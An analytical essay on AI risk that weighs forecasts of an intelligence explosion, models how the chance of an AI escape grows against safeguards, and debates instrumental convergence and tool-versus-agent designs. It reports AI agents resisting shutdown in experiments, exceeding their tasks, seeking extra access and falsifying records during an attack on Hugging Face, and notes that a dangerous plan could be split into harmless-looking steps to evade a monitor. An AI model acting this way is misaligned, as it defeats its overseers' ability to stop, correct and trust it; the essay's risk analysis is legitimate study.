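In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumptions behind the intelligence explosion. According to Bales and colleagues, he expects the rapid growth of recent decades to level off, thinks Chalmers never properly justified the proportionality thesis, and is unconvinced by Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to remain easy to improve. One of the main grounds for such doubts is that ideas get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that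 keeping up the doubling of chip density took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The same example can also support the other side. While research effort grew 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly a millionfold, implying a return to research of about 5. With a return that high, progress can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, if the technology being improved also does the research. Chips did not design their successors, so their high return never caused explosive growth. AI software increasingly helps to write its successors, and the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 suggest that diminishing returns alone would not stop it from accelerating. But those estimates cover only three areas of research and are close enough to 1 that Thorstad's demand for better evidence remains fair.

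A more specific obstacle is the computing needed for experiments to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether more research labour can replace some of these experiments. They used data from four leading AI companies for 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing were good substitutes, so AI could accelerate progress without more chips. When they accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models, more of either was useless without more of the other.

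METR's assessment is some evidence against the view that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. If that view were right, AI could hardly have caused most of a doubling unless Anthropic's computing for experiments had also grown much faster than before. However, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders cannot see the reasons for METR's conclusion.

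Time and data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If every new generation needed such a run, developers could produce at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers worked. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, but in mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts instead. AI research is unusually well suited to this method because an agent can change a program and quickly measure whether it runs better, whereas experiments in biology have to wait for cells to grow.

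Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration possible, in which AI gets better and better at improving AI software without improving much at other kinds of work. This would disappoint investors who expect AI to transform the economy. It would offer less reassurance about escapes, because breaking into computers, like improving AI software, has a clear measure of success, so AI might get better at that too.

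### How good AI is at research

The remaining obstacle is work that AI cannot yet do. If a tenth of a researcher's work still takes as long as before, AI can make the researcher at most ten times as fast, even if it does everything else instantly. Cotra's tenfold figure would therefore be hard to reach if people still had to make many slow decisions.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose quickly, from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Most of the work still involved people more closely, and the share does not measure whether AI did the parts that matter most.

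Chan and colleagues note that AI sometimes beats human experts at parts of AI research. Working on its own, it has found better solutions to a research problem in AI safety, and in some situations it predicts more accurately which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. This could also ease the shortage of computing, because an AI that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

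In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept papers more readily than main conferences, so the result is better evidence that AI can take a project from idea to paper than that its ideas are important.

Chan and colleagues also list serious weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that score well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive in real work.

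These findings are reasonably consistent. AI can already beat experts at some parts of research, but it still fails at some problems that experienced people can solve, and people have to check what it reports. These mixed abilities would allow the doubling METR found, since much of AI development consists of trying many variations and measuring which works best. They are also a reason to expect a growth spurt followed by a slower period, if progress comes to depend on the problems AI still cannot solve.

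But this evidence goes out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues mention some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. A company also does not need its AI to match its best scientists at everything, because the scientists can spend all their time on the few decisions that agents get wrong and leave the rest to the agents.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by about two decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress at Anthropic is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in their own scenario. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development.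 They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027, and extending the growth in automation at Anthropic gives late 2027. The staff's estimates of their own speed-up give a later date, mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's detailed model, using only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026.

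Several of the methods use the same data from one company, and most assume that a recent trend will continue, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. Even in its most aggressive version, the detailed model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Its February date therefore comes from the small fraction of simulations that happened to match that speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues have not been able to establish why the model failed so badly.

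According to Bales and colleagues, a large 2023 survey of published AI researchers put the chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047 at 50%. In January 2024, over 2,500 predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined forecast of 2032, though for the lower bar of human-level AI.

Different definitions probably explain little of the gap between the survey's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. An AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks would be superhuman and general-purpose in any ordinary sense, yet Lifland and colleagues think it could well arrive about twenty years earlier than the survey's forecast. The survey's age explains more of the gap, since the researchers answered about three years before METR's assessment. Many of them would probably give earlier dates now, but their old answers don't show how much earlier.

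Much also depends on whether AI's success at well-specified tasks will extend to everything else. General-purpose AI would have to handle unclear instructions, difficult clients and results that take years to judge. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to overcome AI's weaknesses in these areas quickly. If the acceleration stays limited to well-specified tasks, AI could take over most AI research in 2027 or 2028 and the survey's date in the 2040s could still be right.

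Past predictions are a poor guide to which side to trust. Brookings notes that the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but by 2023 they did not. More recently, Cotra and Greenblatt have both underestimated the pace of progress, although they know the evidence as well as anyone. Lifland and colleagues' dates depend so heavily on one company and one year of acceleration that they are better treated as a serious possibility than as the most likely outcome. But the survey is no reason to expect twenty years without serious risk. It gave even odds that superhuman AI would arrive by 2047, and an AI would need much less ability to escape.

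## How growth changes the chance of losing control

A small yearly risk can become large within a decade if it grows exponentially. Let r be the yearly rate of dangerous escapes, meaning escapes that would lead to a catastrophe if nobody stopped them. Suppose r starts at 0.001, or one such escape in a thousand years. This number and the growth rates below are invented, like those in the earlier formula for many systems. If r stays at 0.001, the chance of at least one dangerous escape within ten years is about 1%. If r doubles every year, the chance is about 77%.

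More capable systems, and more of them, push r up, while better safeguards push it down. Let g be the number of times r doubles in a year once both effects are counted. Starting from r0, the expected number of dangerous escapes in T years is

E = r0 × (2^(gT) − 1) / (g × ln 2),

or simply r0 × T if g is zero. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−E). In every row of the table, growing capability doubles r each year, and only the pace of the safeguards differs.

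| Safeguards halve r | Net effect on r | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Doubles every year | 77% |
| Every two years | Doubles every two years | 9% |
| Every year | Stays constant | 1% |
| Every eight months | Halves every two years | 0.3% |

The chance of losing control depends on the gap between how fast capability grows and how fast safeguards improve, so showing that capability grows exponentially is not enough to make the argument. Safeguards that improve half as fast as capability greatly reduce the chance of losing control within ten years, but they mostly delay the danger. The chance in that row still reaches 77% after 18 years.

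The starting rate matters less than one might expect. If r started at 0.0001 and doubled every year, the chance would reach 77% only about 3.3 years later than if r started at 0.001. The exception is a starting rate of zero. If a dangerous escape needs something AI systems lack entirely, such as a way to run without human maintenance, doubling their other abilities doesn't raise the chance until they have it.

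Growth also makes a record without dangerous escapes less reassuring. When r doubles every year, the chance of no dangerous escape in the first five years is still 96%, compared with 99.5% when r is constant. Five years without one would therefore barely help distinguish the two cases, yet the chance of a dangerous escape in the next five years is 76% if r keeps doubling and 0.5% if it is constant. Minor incidents are more informative because there are more of them, although a rising count may partly reflect better detection.

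### Warning time

If a capability is at one-eighth of a dangerous level, it is three doublings away. Three doublings would take 21 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months, but only about 11 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

The calculation is more useful for working out how early to start building a defence. Suppose new shutdown controls in power stations take two years to install. To finish in time, people have to begin when the capability is about 1/11 of the dangerous level at the slower pace of growth, or about 1/100 at the faster pace. At 1/100, the danger may look too remote to justify the cost.

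Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, either. If it is half as high as people think, they have one doubling less warning, which is a third of the warning in the first example. Outsiders have even less if the most capable models are still unreleased, because their warning starts only when they learn what those models can do.

### Does danger grow as fast as capability?

The doubling times above describe METR's time horizon, and doubling it does not make a system twice as dangerous. METR's success curve gives some idea of the relationship. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 160 hours, and β, the steepness of the curve, is 1. Raising the time horizon from 10 hours to 20 nearly doubles the chance of success, from 6% to 11%, but raising it from 160 hours to 320 increases the chance only from 50% to 67%. If β is 2, going from 10 hours to 20 quadruples the chance,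 though from just 0.4%. Danger could therefore grow more slowly or more quickly than the time horizon. The curve also covers only what a system can do if it tries, and whether it tries depends on its training and instructions.

Danger may also depend on thresholds. Suppose each copy of an escaped system starts 0.9 more copies on average before somebody shuts it down. One escape then leads to about ten copies in total before the copying stops. If each copy starts 1.1 others on average, the number can keep growing until something else stops it. A small gain in ability could turn a nuisance into a worldwide problem, after years of growth that made little difference. If danger works like this, the smooth curve in the model above is wrong, and r stays near zero before it jumps.

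Tests of hacking ability show how progress can fall short of a threshold. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan for so long. AISI's simulated networks also lack active defenders, so a model that completed every step might still fail against a well-protected company.

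Defenders use the same improving models, so some of the growth that raises r also lowers it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. But fixes can help attackers until users receive them. GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, turned published Firefox browser fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, according to Lee (2026) in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*.

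October 2026 brought so many critical flaws that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. He also thinks the effort to patch the internet has sped up, and he reads reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. That reading is generous, because a team already at its limit cannot double its work again. If better models find flaws faster but the same staff must still install the fixes, safeguards will improve more slowly than attacks.

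### Open-weight models and "only one"

Premise 2 could come true even if every leading company controlled its own systems perfectly, because the capabilities of the best models reach everyone some months later in open-weight models. The people who run open-weight models have no duty to oversee them, and AISI points out that they can often undo the training that makes these models refuse harmful requests.

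*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

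The lag in hacking ability, which matters more for an escape, appears to be longer. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026), who make this comparison in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Its next update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

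Estimates of how far open-weight models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what open-weight models can do in an unfamiliar situation. For overall ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimated lags of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

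A steady lag means that open-weight models improve at the same exponential rate as the frontier, only later, so defenders with access to the best models have a lead. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the best closed model is about 1.8 times as capable as the best open one with a lag of three months, and about 3.5 times as capable with a lag of six and a half months. These ratios are rough because the lag and the doubling time come from different tests. Still, the first system to escape using an open-weight model will probably face defenders with somewhat better AI, which lowers c, the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe.

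The same lag creates more chances for an escape. Open-weight models are cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Open-weight models also have weak safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against protected Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

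Developers can remove a dangerous skill before they publish the weights. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI's result suggests that the model still has considerable hacking ability.

Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting a single frontier model no longer keeps its abilities away from criminals. This is right over a year or more, but Anthropic's restriction came about five months before the company judged an open-weight model to have comparable abilities, and defenders used that time to find thousands of flaws. A delay of a few months is useful if people know what to fix, but it is far too short for a defence that takes years to build.

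### Amodei's case for slowing down

If the chance of losing control depends on how much faster capability grows than safeguards, people can reduce it by speeding up safeguards or slowing down capability. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei warned that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of the latest models, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after. In September, he argued for "pacing the frontier", in which companies would take enough time to align and protect their models without halting training, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

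He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts how far competitors can coordinate.
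3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Present models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could now use the extra year or two he mentions to understand why and to prevent it. Returning from a doubling time of 3.6 months to one of seven would add about ten months to the eleven in the warning-time example, which is nearly the one year at the low end of his range. The extra time would help only if safety research kept its pace, and some of that research uses the same models that a slowdown would delay.

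*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would pause development only when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. This suits dangers with a threshold and barely slows development while models are harmless. But if models first fail the tests just one doubling before the dangerous level, only 3.6 months remain at the recent pace. Limiting the rate of progress in advance is safer when nobody knows where the threshold is, though it also delays models that would have been harmless.

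Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account delay would postpone those cures. Pacing also requires nearly every developer to cooperate. If the closed companies halved their pace and open-weight developers kept theirs, a three-month lag would disappear in about six months. That assumes the open-weight developers do not depend on the companies ahead of them. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress, slowing the frontier would slow them too. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot denies this. 佘 counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence for the denial because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

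### Does pacing mainly serve the leading companies?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's essay, but the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it an argument to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports both reactions and notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) also suggests a commercial motive, since a race that costs billions may not be the best sales pitch.

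Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes the most detailed version of this criticism. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and believes that Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also rejects comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of the staff's pay will eventually apply for a job there.

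METR's time at Anthropic supports some of this, since one of METR's staff was offered a job and Anthropic kept evidence out of the published report. Voluntary access is still better than none, because outsiders learned of the acceleration partly through METR. But an evaluator who cannot publish the evidence or stop a training run cannot enforce a speed limit. Amodei wants governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a law that could block unsafe models. Karpf's objection is therefore a stronger argument against letting the industry write its own rules than against slowing down.

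The companies' behaviour in the following weeks gives critics another reason for doubt. 佘 points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagship models in September and October while calling for brakes on frontier AI. Releases measure the pace of development imperfectly, because a company may have trained a model months earlier, but they show that competition had not paused.

A selfish motive for warning about AI would not show that the danger is unreal. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also kill us all. They add that independent researchers such as Hinton share the concern.

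Another objection is that Amodei extrapolates too much from one summer of fast progress and one incident. His forecast that a swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months depends on the acceleration continuing and extending to attacks on well-defended targets. Naam's finding that agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks is a reason to doubt that it will extend to such attacks. The forecast also accounts for growth in capability but not for better safeguards, though OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their monitoring after the incidents.

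The case for pacing holds even if that date is wrong by a year or two, because defences that take years to build would still be unfinished. It would be much weaker if safeguards were already improving as fast as the danger grows. METR has measured a doubling time for AI capability, but nobody has measured a comparable one for safeguards, so neither Amodei nor his critics can show whether the danger or the safeguards are growing faster.

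## The objection that AI will remain a tool

If AI always remained a tool, it would matter much less whether danger or safeguards were growing faster. People give three reasons for expecting AI to remain a tool: it has no drives of its own, people can choose to build tools instead of agents, and institutions will adopt AI too slowly and carefully to lose control of it. Refuting one of these claims does not refute the others. For instance, an AI without drives might still be an agent, and a careful society could keep even an AI that seeks power away from anything important.

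### The claim that AI has no drives

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, makes this claim most directly. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argues that computers have no goals or intentions apart from their instructions, so even a superintelligent AI would wait for input. If a program does something its user did not intend, he considers that a bug, which he sees as very different from the program developing its own goals. He saw the attack on Hugging Face as an illustration, because the AI, once free, went on to finish its assigned task. In an October interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the fear that AI will "come alive" and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite,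 though he takes agents more seriously.

Yann LeCun draws a similar lesson from the incidents of 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what people had asked, in sandboxes (isolated test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October. He said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that a superhuman AI will not suddenly appear because progress comes gradually in many fields.

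These remarks are about ability, pace and bad engineering. LeCun made an older argument about drives in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. It says that evolution gave animals the urge to survive and dominate, and that a machine can be intelligent without it. The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise treats the wish to dominate as a product of evolution, not of intelligence. Chess programs fit this view well, since they can beat any human player but do nothing to prevent someone from closing them during a game.

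### How a task can create a reason to survive

The standard reply is that a system with a task has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if it has no wish to live. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so a system can have drives without having feelings. His example, in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More money and computing power would also help it win.

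Bostrom generalised this reasoning in his thesis of instrumental convergence. He proposed that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek self-preservation, resources, better technology and greater intelligence. They would also tend to protect their goals from change, since an agent whose goal changes is less likely to achieve the original one.

LeCun debated the thesis in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, with probability q, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 1 − q to 1, so it presses the button however small q is. Russell stresses that this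 takes no hatred and no built-in survival instinct, in a passage that Parlons Futur reproduces.

LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that people could add more safeguards if it misbehaved in unexpected ways.

Such a safeguard has to outweigh anything the system might gain by ignoring it. Suppose that in Russell's example the coffee is worth 1 point to the robot and disabling a person loses it 10 points. Pressing the button that disables the person then gains at most 1 point and loses 10, so the robot never presses it, and LeCun is right about this case. But if the task is worth 1,000 points and the chance of being switched off is 5%, pressing the button gains 50 points on average and still loses only 10. The safeguard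 also has to cover every harmful way of preventing shutdown, such as locking the person out or lying to them. Adding safeguards later works only if the system lets people change it, and its existing goal may give it a reason not to.

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* explains that it is difficult to write rules covering all unacceptable behaviour, because people can describe such behaviour only approximately. The gaps do not matter if a system can easily reach its goal within the rules, but if the goal is hard to reach, the system is likely to find loopholes, much as a team of lawyers finds ways to raise profits within the letter of the law.

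A more intelligent system might avoid crude misunderstandings. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. Hinton still worries, because an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. He thinks a much smarter AI would often take control away from people simply because that is the way "to get stuff done".

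Someone who gives this reply can accept much of what Kaplan says. An AI that harms people while pursuing its assigned task does have a bug, but a bug in a capable agent could be enough for an escape. Kaplan also wrote the day after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, before investigators had shown that the agents tried to falsify records. Cotra later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it might be useful to the group. That is a mild case of seeking resources for an ordinary task. But some agents sacrificed their own runs, which is evidence against self-preservation.

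### What instrumental convergence assumes

The philosopher Thorstad, who also doubts the intelligence explosion, is the thesis's most detailed critic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one.

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses its own.

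Thorstad accepts that something can be useful for many goals, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. To establish the third claim, someone has to show that AI systems will care far too little about not disempowering people, or will value something else so much that it outweighs that concern. In the coffee example, the safeguard would have to be too small or the task too valuable.

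Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in systems that understand human morality. Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to test cancer treatments faster. Thorstad told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would do the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a good answer in conversation does not guarantee good behaviour during a long task. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that they were going beyond their task and carried on.

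Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compare how many options different choices leave open. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the state it values most is picked at random from the ten, shutting down is the best choice only 10% of the time.

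Thorstad replies by imagining that, instead of shutting down, the agent can enter and never leave Dreamland, a network of 90 harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the same reasoning, the best state would be in Dreamland about 91% of the time, so most agents would go there and harm no one. Adding Dreamland seems an absurd way to make AI safe because training, rather than chance, determines what an agent values, and counting possible goals does not reveal which ones training produces.

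*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. It assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Such an agent never does worse by choosing an option that leaves open everything another does and more. But few real choices are like this. A job in Oslo and a job in Rome each open possibilities that the other closes, so we can't predict which one someone will take just from knowing that they want power. An agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power is an exception. That power would let it bring about almost any outcome, so taking the opportunity would serve almost any goal.

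This exception matters for the argument from one escape because instrumental convergence predicts most about a system close to overwhelming power, and little about an agent with a few permissions and a small task. Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore only modest evidence that a much stronger one would behave well. But the prediction depends on the system having goals stable enough for it to count as a maximiser, and nobody has shown that present models do.

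The coffee robot example makes the case for self-preservation look stronger than it is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence but quotes a critic who sees no "better than even odds" that an agent with unknown goals will make choices that promote its own survival. The coffee robot has a known goal that it can achieve only while it is running. An agent whose goal was to get a message delivered might have no reason to keep running once another program was set to deliver it.

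TurnTrout's *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* concludes that LeCun and Russell should have been debating how probable power-seeking is. Their toy cases can show that a machine without emotions could seek power, which refutes the simplest form of the claim that power-seeking requires human-like drives, but they cannot establish how often training would produce such a machine.

### What happens when models are told to stop

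Experiments give some idea of how often a task makes a model resist shutdown. The main example in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) is a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

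When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In separate tests of three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance by also explaining how the model should shut itself down. Resistance also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model, although this should have provoked resistance from any model that wanted to survive.

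These results support both sides. Having a task was enough to make the models resist being stopped, even with no evident wish to live, as Omohundro and Russell would expect. A clear instruction then removed nearly all of the resistance, as LeCun would expect. Thorstad points out that the task was harmless and that most of the 13 models showed little resistance. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

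The claim that AI has no dangerous drives would be more credible if capable agents consistently let people stop them, even when they had long, difficult tasks and a real opportunity to avoid interruption. It would be evidence against the claim if agents resisted a clear order, or if they acquired money or access or copied themselves when their tasks did not require it. Obedience in obvious tests would be weaker evidence, since models can often recognise such tests.

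### Building tools instead of agents

Even if agents tend to seek power, people might not build them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, accused an early AI safety organisation of neglecting this possibility. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes far better than a person can, shows the best one and leaves the user to decide. It has no reason to trick anyone into taking that route. Karnofsky proposed that a far more advanced "tool AI" could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some aim, then explain the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action itself.

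The safety of such a tool depends on whether its user understands the advice. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but someone given a thousand-page plan for a new drug factory may have to follow it on trust, and then human approval adds little protection. With a tool, though, people still have time to ask other experts or another AI before anything happens.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One might design a chip, another test the design and a third look for security flaws. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services, but no single service would have long-term goals of its own.

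Companies now use AI partly as Drexler imagined, giving it separate research tasks that often take a few hours. But a few general-purpose models perform most of these tasks, whereas his safety checks work best when the services differ enough not to share mistakes or conspire. Limiting tasks also didn't provide protection at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents, each given its own small problem, combined their efforts.

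Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a more radical design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. Developers would train the system to understand, not to please users or achieve results. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

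The Scientist AI could help with research and also check the actions of AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. This makes Bengio's proposal more practical than a general refusal to build agents. The limit would have to be extremely low, though, because agents take so many actions. An agent trying to get past this check could also split a dangerous plan into steps that each look harmless.

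### Why agents tend to win

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen answered Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern argues first that agents are more useful than tools. A trading firm whose AI must wait for a person to approve each trade will usually be too late if a rival's AI trades by itself. Agents also have a less dramatic advantage for anyone who wants a job done rather than just a list of instructions.

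Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools. Deciding what to read, which experiment to run, when to use a calculator and how long to think are all actions, and a system that learns to choose them well will find better answers. A pure tool would therefore become worse than an agent even at giving advice. Progress since 2016 largely supports this argument. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and models that can search the web and run programs answer many questions better than models that can't.

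Safety measures can make the disadvantage worse. Thorstad argues that some designs meant to make AI easy to shut down impose a high "safety tax", meaning the system performs worse at its ordinary work. Developers who compete on performance have an incentive to avoid these designs.

In late 2026 the largest AI companies sold agents to the general public. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports that, by October, people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. These products are strong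 evidence that companies will not voluntarily limit themselves to tools, though they do not show that consumer agents are dangerous.

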